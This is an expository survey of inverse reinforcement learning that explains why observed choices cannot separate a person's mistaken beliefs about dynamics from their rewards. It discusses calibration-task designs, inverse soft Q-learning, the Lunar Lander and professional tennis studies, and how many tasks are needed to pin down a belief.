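# Data designs that separate a person's mistaken dynamics beliefs from their rewards

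## Why choices alone cannot tell a false belief from an unusual preference

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates what a person wants from what they do. An observer records the situations the person met and the actions they took, assumes a rule for how wants lead to actions, and uses that rule to infer the wants. The name comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to collect as much of a given reward as it can. The inverse problem is to infer an unknown reward from observed behaviour.

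Engineers and economists studied versions of this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover a controller's cost function from its behavior, and economists have for decades estimated preferences from sequences of choices, which they call dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and find that they have arrived at nearly the same mathematics. The largest published application they know of is a model of drivers' route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

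Suppose a driver always avoids a certain bridge. Perhaps the driver hates bridges, or perhaps the driver has nothing against bridges but wrongly believes that this one is jammed every morning. The record of trips may be exactly the same in both cases, and a longer record does not help. The difference hardly matters for predicting tomorrow's route, but it matters a great deal for helping the driver. A good navigation system would avoid the bridge if the driver hates bridges, but would send the driver across if the driver is only wrong about the traffic.

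### The model of a person choosing

Suppose a beginner is steering a small boat with a tiller. The *state* is the boat's position and heading, and the *actions* are pushes of the tiller. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Pushing the tiller left turns the boat right, which surprises people. A beginner who expects it to turn the boat left has a false *dynamics belief*. We write a dynamics belief as T(s'|s,a), the probability the person assigns to landing in state s' after taking action a in state s. The *reward* r(s,a) measures how much the person wants to take action a in state s, leaving aside what comes later. The *policy* π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, which an observer with a long enough record can estimate by counting.

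To get from policy to reward the observer needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is soft-optimal choice: people take better-looking actions more often, but not always. Let Q(s,a) stand for the value the person believes action a to have in state s, future included. Then

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ),

where the sum runs over all available actions b and λ is the choice noise. A large λ makes choices nearly random, and as λ shrinks towards zero the person always takes the best-looking action. Setting λ = 1 just means measuring reward in units of the noise, and the formulas from here on do that. The believed values come from the soft Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states after it:

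Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s'), with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,b).

The first sum runs over next states s'. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, says how much the person cares about the future. V(s) is a smoothed version of "the value of the best action here": it is at least as large as the biggest Q(s,b), and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Combining the two formulas gives the identity on which everything below depends:

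log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Economists and machine-learning researchers explain this rule differently. Economists assume that people always choose what is best for them, but that each option carries a random bonus or penalty the observer cannot see. Machine-learning researchers assume that people get some value from keeping their choices random. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) derives the same equations from both explanations, so no record of states and actions can tell them apart.

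Papers on the subject nearly always use the real dynamics where T appears here. An observer who uses T instead assumes that the person plans well, apart from the noise, but with beliefs about the dynamics that may be wrong. The real dynamics still determine where the boat goes, but they affect what the person does once there only through T.

### A fork with one equation and two unknowns

The smallest example has a single choice. A person stands at a fork and can go Left or Right. They believe that Left leads to place A with probability q and otherwise to place B, and that Right does the reverse. Being at A is worth Δ more to them than being at B. Going Left is then worth qΔ more than a sure trip to B, and going Right is worth (1−q)Δ more. The difference between the two is the log-odds of choosing Left:

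log-odds of Left = (2q − 1)Δ.

Suppose the observer watches for a long time and finds log-odds of 1.2, which means the person goes Left about 77% of the time. A person with q = 0.8 and Δ = 2 would do that. So would a person with q = 0.65 and Δ = 4, who is less sure of the way but cares twice as much about getting to A. A person with q = 0.2 and Δ = −2, who wants to be at B and thinks Left is the way there, would also do the same. Watching longer would make the estimate of the log-odds more precise, but it wouldn't show which of these people the observer is watching.

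If Left in fact leads to A only 20% of the time, an assistant choosing on the person's behalf should go Right for someone with Δ = 2 and Left for someone with Δ = −2, even though both people's recorded choices are the same.

One belief, q = 0.5, can be ruled out only under the set-up's unstated assumption that the person cares about nothing but where they end up. At q = 0.5 both turns lead to the same mixture of places, so the formula gives log-odds of zero, and no value of Δ produces 1.2. If the person also has a preference for turning left, worth 1.2, then q = 0.5 fits as well as any other value.

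### Every belief fits every record

The fork is not a special case. Rearranging the identity for log π(a|s) gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s').

For any dynamics belief T, however absurd, and any function V that assigns a number to each state, we can use the formula to compute a reward r from the observed policy. A person with that reward and that belief behaves exactly as observed.

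We can check this by substituting r into the believed value of an action. The terms with T cancel, leaving Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s). Because the probabilities π(a|s) sum to 1, summing exp Q(s,a) over actions gives exp V(s), as the soft Bellman equation requires. That equation has only one solution for a given reward and belief when γ is below 1, so V is this person's value function and π is their policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves this as a theorem for an observer who knows the dynamics. The proof uses T only as a set of probabilities and doesn't require it to be true, so it applies unchanged to false beliefs.

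As long as the reward is unrestricted, choices never rule out a dynamics belief. A beginner who pushes the tiller the wrong way and hits the pier may have misunderstood how tillers work, or may have understood and wanted to hit the pier.

The simplest case of the recipe sets V to zero everywhere, which leaves r(s,a) = log π(a|s). The person then values actions for their own sake, and values most the ones they take most often. This reward fits the choices under every belief about the dynamics, because beliefs about what happens next don't affect a choice when every future has the same value. Rawat and Rust call it a "trivial estimator" that fits behaviour perfectly. It is an implausible account of anyone's motives, but an observer who rejects it for that reason is using knowledge about people that did not come from the record of choices.

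Counting equations and unknowns shows roughly how much information is missing. With n states and k actions, a policy contains n(k−1) free numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The reward contains nk unknowns, and the dynamics belief contains nk(n−1) more. With 10 states and 4 actions, the observer has 30 equations for 40 unknown rewards and 360 unknown beliefs. Rawat and Rust make the same argument with a slightly different tally, though they write "more equations than unknowns" when they should say more unknowns than equations. Because the equations are nonlinear, counting alone proves little, but the recipe above supplies the proof.

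Economists reached the general result first. John Rust stated in 1994 that dynamic choice models are not identified, meaning that even unlimited choice data would be consistent with more than one answer. Magnac and Thesmar then showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) that an observer can recover the utilities of all the other options only after fixing three things: the discount factor, the distribution of the unseen preference shocks, and the person's present and future preferences for one reference option. If any of these changes, different utilities fit the same data.

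Magnac and Thesmar assume that people's beliefs are correct, which is easy to miss. Later authors sometimes cite them, fairly, for the claim that choices cannot separate expectations from preferences. But their theorem shows a more serious problem, because preferences stay undetermined even when the observer knows the beliefs, and unknown beliefs add further ambiguity.

### Potential shaping, and why knowing the belief is not enough

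The part of the gap that survives when T is known has a simple form. In the recipe the function V was arbitrary. Two choices of V that differ by some function Φ give two rewards that differ by

Φ(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) Φ(s').

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this kind of change in 1999 as potential-based reward shaping. Each move from state s to state s' adds Φ(s) to the reward and subtracts γΦ(s'). Over a whole path, the discounted terms cancel except for Φ of the starting state, which the person cannot influence, so the shaping changes the rewards but not the choices. Kang shows that, for fixed dynamics and a fixed discount factor, these are the only changes to a reward that leave a soft-optimal policy the same. With n states, there are therefore n free numbers, one value of Φ for each state.

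This ambiguity is harmless for predicting behaviour in the same setting, but it can cause errors when the dynamics change. The shaping terms cancel on average only under T, the believed dynamics used to compute them. An assistant that wants to help a mistaken person has to take the reward it estimated under T and plan with it under the real dynamics, P. The shaping then leaves a spurious reward of γ Σ (P(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a)) Φ(s'), which is zero wherever the person is right and can be large where they are wrong.

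In the fork example, an observer who knows the person's belief exactly can still give the wrong advice. Suppose the observer knows that q = 0.8. The person actually prefers A to B by 2 and doesn't care which way they turn, so their log-odds of going Left, ignoring discounting, are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Someone who prefers B to A by 3, and values turning left at 4 and turning right at 1, has the same log-odds, 0.6 × (−3) + 4 − 1 = 1.2. If Left really leads to A only 20% of the time, the first person's reward favours Right by 1.2, while the second person's favours Left by 4.8.

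The standard fix is to anchor the reward by assuming that one action's reward is known in every state, usually zero. In Rust's well-known study of bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost the analyst can look up. Given T, the anchor determines all the other rewards. Kang calls this "a normalization, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Each description is right for a different use. Anchoring doesn't limit which behaviour can be described, because any policy fits some anchored reward. But if the anchored action's true reward isn't zero, the estimate is off by a shaping term, the error that reversed the advice at the fork. Rawat and Rust's warning is therefore the one that matters for anyone concerned with false beliefs. Even a correct anchor determines the reward only for a given T, so each belief has its own reward that fits the choices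 perfectly.

### Preferring simple explanations does not help

A natural reply is that perhaps the observer should take the simplest combination of belief and preference that fits the choices. Scientists often face this kind of problem. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and people draw the smooth one.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined a general version of this reply. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", which can be any function from rewards to policies. The planner contains everything about how the person thinks, including false beliefs and biases. Their first theorem is that any reward fits any policy, given a suitable planner. To prove it, they use a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. They also show that, whatever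 an assistant acting on such an inference does, there is some reward under which its shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall any assistant could have.

Armstrong and Mindermann then consider simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations are almost as short as any explanation can be. In the first, the person wants nothing and acts by fixed habit. In the second, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and never looks ahead. In the third, the person hates doing exactly what they do and always picks the worst option available. Each needs little more than a description of the policy, and every explanation that fits must contain at least that much information, because running its program produces the policy. They also prove that reversing the sign of both planner and reward gives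 an explanation of about the same length, so competently pursuing a goal and incompetently pursuing its opposite are about equally simple explanations.

The proofs hold only for programming languages in which a few basic operations, such as flipping a sign or taking a maximum, take little code. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. More importantly, Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They support this with informal arguments, such as that human biases are full of arbitrary detail (the anchoring bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine) and that cultures disagree about what counts as rational. They do prove that simplicity cannot be relied on to exclude the absurd explanations or to get the sign of the reward right.

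Their planners are also much stranger than anything in this section so far, but simplicity probably does not do much better with people who have a false dynamics belief and still try to get what they want. A short program computes the policy from any belief and reward, and another short program computes the reward log π from the policy. Pairing that reward with a trivially simple belief again gives an explanation close to the shortest available. Simplicity also does not favor either of the fork's two sign-reversed explanations, because q = 0.8 with Δ = 2 and q = 0.2 with Δ = −2 take equally long to write down.

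Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or how they reason that cannot be learned from observation alone. They point out that people judge each other's motives and mistakes every day and often agree, so people must already share some such assumptions.

### Assuming that people are right

Most economists assume rational expectations, meaning that the probabilities in people's heads equal the real ones, so that T = P. An observer can estimate P by counting what followed each action in the record, which leaves no unknown beliefs. In the toy example, this removes 360 unknowns. D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel (2021) describe rational expectations as still by far the most popular framework, despite decades of criticism. One critic, Manski (2004), objects in *Measuring Expectations* that observed choices may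 fit many different combinations of preferences and expectations.

The assumption is sensible in some cases. Commuters who have driven the same two roads for years probably know how long each one takes. The assumption is weakest for actions a person never tries, because the person gets no feedback on them. The driver who never goes near the bridge, believing it is jammed, is in this position. Magnac and Thesmar face the same problem in their model. People who always take the best option never see what the others would have brought, so they cannot learn the probabilities from their own experience. To address this, they further assume that people can learn by watching others.

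When the assumption of rational expectations fails, errors in the person's beliefs bias the estimates of their preferences. Van der Klaauw (2011) warns of this bias in general terms in *On the Use of Expectations Data in Estimating Structural Dynamic Choice Models*, and we can calculate its size in the fork example. Suppose the person prefers A to B by Δ = 2 and believes that q = 0.8. If the true value of q is 0.65, an observer who assumes rational expectations solves 0.3 × Δ = 1.2 and reports Δ = 4, mistaking overconfidence about the road for a preference twice as strong as the real one. If the true value is 0.2, the observer reports Δ = −2 and concludes that the person prefers B. An assistant acting on that report goes Left, and the person reaches A with probability 0.2 when they could have reached it with probability 0.8.

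With an unrestricted reward, the true dynamics fit the choices perfectly, as does every other T, so the observer cannot detect a false belief. An observer who restricts the reward can learn a little more. If the person cares only about places, and Left and Right are really a coin toss, then log-odds of 1.2 are impossible under rational expectations. The observer learns that the reward restriction and rational expectations cannot both hold, but not whether the person is wrong about the roads or likes turning left.

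Separating beliefs from rewards therefore requires more than choices from a single task. Every design for doing this adds data or restricts what the person might believe or want, and most do some of each. For example, if the observer knows that Δ = 2, as in the games with known goals that Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine gave their participants, then log-odds of 1.2 imply q = 0.8. If the person reports that q = 0.8, the same equation gives Δ = 2. Behaviour in a second environment also adds data, and Cao and colleagues prove that it can determine the reward up to a constant when the two environments differ enough and the dynamics are known. To restrict the possibilities, a design can assume, for example, that the person holds one belief across many tasks, that their errors belong to a small family, or that they care only about where they end up.

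## Calibration tasks in which the reward is known

An observer who knows what a person wants can infer what the person believes from their choices. The two-stage design therefore starts with calibration tasks, in which the observer knows the reward and fits the person's dynamics belief to their choices. The observer then holds that belief fixed and infers the unknown reward in the target task.

In the fork example, suppose that on a day when the person has no reason of their own to prefer either place, the observer leaves a prize at A that is worth 1 to them, so Δ = 1. If the person goes Left about 65% of the time, the log-odds are 0.6, so 2q − 1 = 0.6 and q = 0.8. Later the observer watches the same person use the fork for their own purposes and finds log-odds of 1.2. Three different people could have produced that result, with q = 0.8, 0.65 and 0.2, but the calibration leaves only the first,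 whose Δ is 2. With the prize at A, the second would have gone Left 57% of the time and the third 35%.

Larger tasks are harder in two ways. The observer still has to anchor or restrict the reward in the target task because of potential shaping. Larger tasks also usually involve more unknown beliefs than the single number at the fork, far too many for one calibration task to determine. Researchers therefore use several calibration tasks, describe the belief with a few parameters, or do both.

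### Separating choice noise from belief

The calculation above assumed that the choice noise λ is 1. When λ is unknown, the log-odds of Left are (2q − 1)Δ/λ, and calibration with Δ = 1 recovers only the ratio (2q − 1)/λ = 0.6. A person with q = 0.8 and λ = 1 has the same ratio as someone with q = 0.65 and λ = 0.5, who is less sure of the way but chooses more consistently.

For the same fork, the ratio is enough. Dividing 1.2 by 0.6 gives Δ = 2, twice the value of the prize, for either person. The ratio is not enough when the belief enters the target task in a different way. Suppose the prize is back at A, and the person is as likely to turn Left as to take a taxi that goes straight there. The taxi's cost to them, in money and annoyance, must then equal the extra value of arriving for certain rather than with chance q, which is 1 − q of a prize. That is 0.2 for one person and 0.35 for the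 other.

To separate noise (λ) from belief (q), the observer needs a choice whose outcomes are fully visible, so that beliefs about the dynamics don't affect it. For example, the prize could lie in plain view on one of two tables. The log-odds of walking to that table are then 1/λ. Log-odds of 1 would imply λ = 1 and q = 0.8, while log-odds of 2 would imply λ = 0.5 and q = 0.65.

This extra task also protects against misjudging how much the person likes the prize. If the prize is worth v to them instead of 1, the log-odds are v/λ at the tables and (2q − 1)v/λ at the fork. Dividing the second by the first gives 2q − 1, which doesn't depend on v or λ.

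This method works only if the person is equally noisy in both tasks. Walking to a visible prize is easier than choosing a road, and people probably make fewer mistakes at it. If someone's q is 0.8 and their noise is 1 at the fork but 0.5 at the tables, the observer would estimate q as 0.65. A fitted noise level may also absorb errors that are not random. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) uses simulated people to test whether fitting the noise level can compensate for biases the observer has not modelled, such as optimism. If it can, an observer who uses fitted noise to isolate a false belief may mistake part of that belief's effect for noise.

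### Inverse soft Q-learning

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) extended the two-stage design to tasks with many steps. Its algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, infers the person's beliefs about the dynamics using only pairs of state and action. It ignores what happened after each action because those outcomes would reveal only the real dynamics, and the data don't include the state the person expected.

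Suppose there are several calibration tasks, numbered i, with known rewards R_i. Each task has its own value function Q_i, because an action that is good for reaching one goal may be bad for reaching another. All the tasks share one dynamics belief T. For any guess at these functions, we can measure how far the values are from those that a person with belief T and reward R_i would hold:

δ_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) − Σ T(s'|s,a) [R_i(s,a,s') + γ V_i(s')].

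This is the Bellman error, and it is zero everywhere when Q_i satisfies the soft Bellman equation. The algorithm looks for the Q_i and T that minimise

− Σ log π_i(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ_i(s,a)²,

where the first sum runs over the recorded choices in all tasks, the second runs over all tasks, states and actions, and ρ sets the weight of the penalty.

The first term is small when the values make the recorded choices likely. By itself it does not constrain T, since freely chosen values can fit any behaviour. The penalty links the values to T. Because the rewards are fixed, the algorithm can reduce a large Bellman error only by changing the belief or by changing the values, which may worsen the fit to the choices. At the fork with a prize of 1, the penalty is zero when Q(Left) = q and Q(Right) = 1 − q. The choices fit best when those two values differ by 0.6, so both conditions hold at q = 0.8.

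When there are too many states to list, Reddy and colleagues penalize the Bellman error only at states that a randomly acting player visits. They also assume that the person expects exactly one next state for each action, which reduces the sum over next states to a single term. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), one anonymous reviewer pointed out that a penalty is weaker than a constraint because it doesn't force the Bellman error to zero. Rawat and Rust describe a similar compromise in economics, a 2024 estimator by Luo and Sang that also adds a penalty on the Bellman error to the likelihood. Its guarantees require the approximation of Q to become more flexible as the data grow.

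The method also assumes that the belief stays the same throughout the recording. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for people who have practised with a system and still find it unintuitive.

Researchers can test the method on simulated users because they know what those users believe. In one test, the user steered a point with four arrow keys that changed its velocity. The user believed that the keys moved the point directly, without inertia, and so kept overshooting the target. From 49 tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each, the algorithm recovered this false belief. The method can therefore work when its assumptions hold and data are plentiful.

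### Two stages against joint estimation

An observer could also skip calibration and estimate the reward, the dynamics belief and the real dynamics together. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) proposes a method for this, called SERD, which searches for the combination that makes the recorded behaviour most probable.

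Each recorded step contributes two factors to that probability, π(a|s) for the choice and P(s'|s,a) for what happened next. The reward and the belief affect only the first factor, and the real dynamics affect only the second. So if the belief can differ freely from reality, the recorded outcomes give no information about it, and the degeneracy between belief and reward returns. SERD does better when the person's beliefs are right. An expert's choices then give information about parts of the world missing from the record, because the expert knows what would happen there. Herman and colleagues mainly wanted this gain, and according to Reddy and colleagues, the experiments by Herman and colleagues constrained the belief to equal the real dynamics.

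Reddy and colleagues compared three methods in a simulated world of 49 cells. They scrambled the simulated user's four movement keys, so that pressing "left" might move the user down, and gave the user a matching false belief about what each key did. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumed the user knew the keys' real effects. A variant of SERD estimated the false belief and the reward together. The two-stage method learned the belief from tasks with known rewards and then inferred the unknown reward. The researchers scored each method by planning with its inferred reward and measuring how much of the true reward the plan collected.

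Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed, while the two-stage method recovered accurate rewards. Joint estimation did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, as the degeneracy would lead us to expect. Joint estimation is designed to work without known rewards, so the comparison mostly shows the value of the calibration data. Reddy and colleagues add that their own algorithm can in principle run without known rewards, but then usually fails to find the correct belief.

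The simulation also made the second stage easier. It assigned rewards to cells rather than actions, which leaves little room for potential shaping, because shaping usually changes the rewards of different actions in the same cell by different amounts. The simulated user also actually chose by the soft-optimal rule, and its only systematic error was a false belief.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to drop that last assumption by using calibration tasks to learn a person's whole way of planning, including any errors. They trained a neural network to take a map and a known reward and output the person's choices. They then froze the network and adjusted the reward in the target task until the network's output matched the person's choices there. Their simulated people included some who were overconfident or underconfident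 about where a move would take them, which amounts to a false dynamics belief.

Learning the bias helped somewhat, but replacing an exact planning calculation with a neural network did much more harm. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, observers need a middle ground between learning everything from data and assuming a known bias. Inverse soft Q-learning is one such compromise. It assumes how people plan and learns only their beliefs, so it must attribute every systematic mistake to a false belief, including mistakes with other causes.

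### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues tested whether the model suits real people by having 12 people play Lunar Lander. The player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could stand in nine places, which gave nine calibration tasks. The researchers assumed a reward with a large bonus for landing between the flags, a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds, and smaller penalties for speed, tilt and moving away from the landing site. The players learned the rules, practised for 9 to 18 rounds, and then played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. Some played the assisted rounds first, so that practice would not favour either condition.

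Seven numbers, including engine power and game speed, control the physics of the game. The researchers drew 100 random settings of these numbers and represented the players' belief as a mixture of them. Game speed mattered far more than the rest, so they then varied it alone. A game slower than the real one best explained the players' choices. Forces are weaker in a slower game, and the players often crashed into the ground, steering as though they underestimated gravity.

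The assistance program used this slow game to translate the players' commands. At each moment it calculated the state that the player's command would produce next in the slow game, then chose the command that would bring the real craft closest to that state. The program did not need to know where the player wanted to land.

With assistance, players landed successfully significantly more often (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed significantly less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). The paper plots both rates. On a seven-point scale, players' average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

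These results concern only the first stage and the assistance built on it. Reddy and colleagues did not use the recovered belief to infer an unknown reward from a person's play. A NeurIPS reviewer had suggested a simple test of this in which players would have a slightly different objective, such as hovering.

### Other explanations for the slow game

The players' rewards may have differed from the one the designers specified. They probably shared the main goal, since even without assistance they rated their agreement that they understood how to complete the task at 6.42 out of 7 on average. But the study did not measure how much they minded speed or tilt. Someone who enjoys a fast descent would brake later than is optimal under the assumed reward. Because the algorithm cannot change the reward, it would have to attribute the late braking to a belief that the craft falls slowly.

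At the fork, an error of this kind can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a person values turning left at 0.9 and believes that Left leads to A with probability 0.35. With the prize at A, their log-odds of going Left are −0.3 + 0.9 = 0.6. An observer who thinks they care only about the prize infers q = 0.8. If the person later goes Left with log-odds of 1.2 when pursuing their own goals, the observer infers Δ = 2, a preference for A. The correct equation is −0.3Δ + 0.9 = 1.2, which gives Δ = −1, so the person actually prefers B.

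The observer could have caught this by moving the prize. With the prize at B, this person would have log-odds of 1.2, while someone with q = 0.8 and no taste for turning left would have log-odds of −0.6. Moving the flags in Lunar Lander also reveals some tastes, such as a liking for one side of the screen. It does not help with speed and tilt, because the assumed penalties for them are the same at all nine sites. Refitting the belief with several plausible rewards would show how much the slow game depends on the designers' version of the reward. The paper reports no such check, although Reddy has made the code public.

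Slow reactions could also produce the result. A player may know exactly how fast the craft falls and still fire the engine too late. The model does not include reaction time, so it treats the late command as a deliberate choice, one that would make more sense in a slower game. A NeurIPS reviewer raised the possibility of real-time limits in the grid world, but the users there were simulated and had no such limits. The concern applies much better to Lunar Lander. Golub and colleagues included a sensory delay in their earlier model of monkeys controlling a brain-machine interface, but inverse soft Q-learning does not include one. The same reviewer mentioned collecting data by showing people single states and asking for an action without revealing what follows. With the game paused like this, errors from slow reactions should disappear and errors from false beliefs should remain.

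Reddy and colleagues themselves raise the further possibility that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because they lack the time or mental capacity to plan with the full one. The recovered dynamics would then describe how the person plans rather than what they believe. This difference might not matter for a navigation aid, but it would for a teacher, because explaining the physics would not help a player who already knows it.

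No one can observe a player's true belief directly, so Reddy and colleagues take the success of the assistance as a reason for confidence in the belief they recovered. This is fairly weak evidence, because a program that translates every command into its effect in a slower game makes the craft respond more gently, which could help almost anyone, whatever they believe. With assistance, the craft's average speed did fall by 30%, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. The researchers built each player's assistance from the unassisted rounds of earlier players, and then confirmed that the player's own rounds gave the same model. That agreement could reflect a false belief about gravity shared by all 12 people, but it could also reflect human reaction times, which they shared too. A comparison with assistance based on an arbitrary slow speed, chosen without looking at anyone's play,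 would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Professional tennis, where players want to win

Professional tennis avoids some of these problems. Players have strong reasons to win, and a server has time to choose a direction before hitting the ball. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) used these features to estimate what top players believe about their own serves. Rawat and Rust cite the study, which Rust co-authored, as an example of how a known reward helps to identify beliefs.

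In tennis, one player serves for a whole game and wins it by taking at least four points and at least two more than the opponent. A server who misses a first serve gets a second one. In the model, the state includes the score, whether this is a first or second serve, and the directions of the last two first serves. The actions are serving to the receiver's left, right or body. The reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The dynamics belief is the server's estimate, for each direction and state, of the chances of landing the serve and then of winning the rally.

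Anderson and colleagues describe this belief with 32 parameters and add one more for choice noise. They fitted the model to ten pairings of six players who had all been ranked first in the world, with 1,050 to 2,372 serves per pairing. They also estimated the real chances from observed outcomes, without assuming anything about the server's goal.

If players had known their real chances, most of them could have served much better. Anderson and colleagues calculate that Novak Djokovic could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Rafael Nadal from 83% to 93.7%, and that Nadal could have raised his against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%. Such large gains are possible because tennis scoring lets small advantages add up over a game. A server who goes from winning 50% of points to 55% goes from winning 50% of games to 62.3%. Anderson and colleagues found improvements in all 99 combinations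 of server, receiver and court surface that they tested, and they attribute the missed gains mainly to false beliefs rather than an inability to plan.

However, the beliefs they recover depend on what they assume the server is trying to win. They fitted the model separately under the assumptions that servers try to win the whole game, the current point, or just the current serve. The beliefs fitted under each assumption imply a chance of winning the game, which we can compare with how often the server really won.

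| Server and receiver | Games actually won | Implied chance if the aim is the game | Implied chance if the aim is the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 78.6% | 64.1% | 80.7% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72.1% | 58.4% | 71.8% |
| Sampras to Agassi | 88.5% | 75.7% | 86.6% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 82.9% | 79.7% | 85.0% |

An observer who assumes that Nadal plays to win the game would conclude that he is far too pessimistic about his serve against Federer. If the observer instead assumes that he plays to win the point, they would find him about right overall, though still mistaken about which serve directions work best. On a standard measure that weighs fit against the number of parameters, winning the point was the best assumption for four of the ten pairings, winning the serve for three, and winning the game for one. For the other two, a purely statistical description of the serves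 scored better than all three assumptions.

A server who knew the true probabilities would win nearly as many games by always playing for the point as by planning for the whole game. The difference is at most one percentage point in these ten pairings, so it is hard to tell from the results which aim a server has. So even where everyone agrees that the players want to win, a small uncertainty about whether they are trying to win the point or the game can produce a large difference in the beliefs the observer infers.

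Anderson and colleagues also use outcomes differently from inverse soft Q-learning, fitting one set of probabilities to both the server's choices and the results of the serves. Their estimated beliefs are therefore a compromise between what would explain the choices and what happened. Including the results probably brings the estimates closer to the truth, especially for parts of the belief that have little effect on the choices. Fitting the choices moves the estimates away from the truth because the fitted noise is very small. A server with almost no noise will mix directions only if they seem almost equally good, so the fit distorts the probabilities to make the directions seem so.

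A server may also mix directions because a receiver would eventually notice if the server always picked the best one. The model leaves this out by treating the receiver's behaviour as fixed. Anderson and colleagues accept this, and do not advise professionals to adopt the optimal strategies they calculated. They reply that in equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy, every direction a server uses would win equally often, and they found that this did not hold for most of the pairings. They also calculated mixed strategies that would be harder for a receiver to detect, and these still did better than the players' actual strategies.

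A referee raised the separate problem that players may know things the observer does not. A server with a sore shoulder may rightly avoid a serve that usually works, and an observer who knows only the usual success rate would mistake this for a false belief. Anderson and colleagues answer that their recommended strategies would win more often on average even without such private knowledge. That is a good reason to think the players could do better, but it does not show what they believed when they served. Anderson and colleagues regard field experiments as the ultimate test of their recommended serves. If professionals tried these serves and won more games, the experiment would support the estimates of the real chances, but an observer would still have to infer the players' original beliefs from their choices.

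## Assuming one dynamics belief across many tasks

An observer who uses calibration tasks assumes that the person has the same dynamics belief in all of them and in the target task. This assumption may be false. If it holds, the observer can learn more about the belief from each new task, because a belief affects choices differently depending on what the person wants.

Suppose a visitor can board an unmarked bus or stay put. They believe the bus goes to A with probability 0.5, to B with probability 0.3 and to C with probability 0.2. If an observer places a prize worth 1 at A, and staying put is worth nothing, the log-odds of boarding are 0.5. This reveals the probability the visitor assigns to A, but they would board just as often if their probabilities for B and C were swapped. Moving the prize to B gives log-odds of 0.3, which reveals the probability for B. The probabilities must sum to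 1, so the observer then knows all three.

The same thing happens in larger tasks. Let r_i be the reward in task i and V_i the person's value function there. Subtracting the identity log π = Q − V for one action b from the same identity for another action a gives

log π_i(a|s) − log π_i(b|s) = r_i(s,a) − r_i(s,b) + γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,b)] V_i(s').

The belief enters only through the last sum, which weights it by the values V_i(s'). Tasks with different goals have different weights, so they show different weighted sums, or projections, of the same belief. Tasks with the same goal add little. For example, a hundred tasks with prizes of various sizes at A would never show whether the visitor expects the bus to go to B or to C.

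### What goes wrong with a single task

With only one task, the inferred belief can be absurd even when the observer knows the reward. Reddy and colleagues point out that their algorithm may settle on the belief that every action, from every state, leads to the best state for that task, so no action would be a mistake to someone who held it.

As stated, this belief predicts that the person presses buttons at random, since all the buttons look equally good. A slightly different belief can fit other behaviour too. Under it, each action leads to either the best state or the worst one, and the actions the person takes more often have a slightly higher chance of leading to the best. If the two states differ enough in value, the observer can set these chances to match the recorded log-odds.

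One belief has to explain a person's choices for both targets, so adding a second target can show that the person doesn't believe every button leads to one of two fixed places. Someone who believed that would have little reason to change buttons when the target moved, but real people do press different buttons for different targets.

### How many tasks an unrestricted belief needs

In a 7×7 grid with four actions, an unrestricted belief assigns each of the 49 × 4 pairs of cell and action a probability for each of 49 next cells. The probabilities for each pair sum to 1, so the belief contains 49 × 4 × 48 = 9,408 free numbers. The policy in one task contains 49 × 3 = 147. If the observer knows every reward, they need at least 9,408 / 147 = 64 tasks to determine the belief.

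If each task instead has its own unknown reward that depends only on the cell, 49 of the task's 147 equations go towards finding that reward. The other 98 constrain the belief, so the observer needs about 96 tasks. If the reward can also depend on the action, no number of tasks is enough. Each task then adds 196 unknown rewards, or 147 if one action's reward is fixed at zero, so it adds at least as many unknowns as equations. Any belief fits all the tasks, because the method that finds a matching reward for one task works for each of the others.

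These counts are necessary but do not guarantee an answer. Sixty-four tasks with nearly the same target would meet the count and still leave most of the belief undetermined. The counts also leave out the constraint that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which sometimes helps. If the visitor is certain that the bus goes to A, a single prize there gives log-odds of 1, and the observer then knows that B and C have probability zero.

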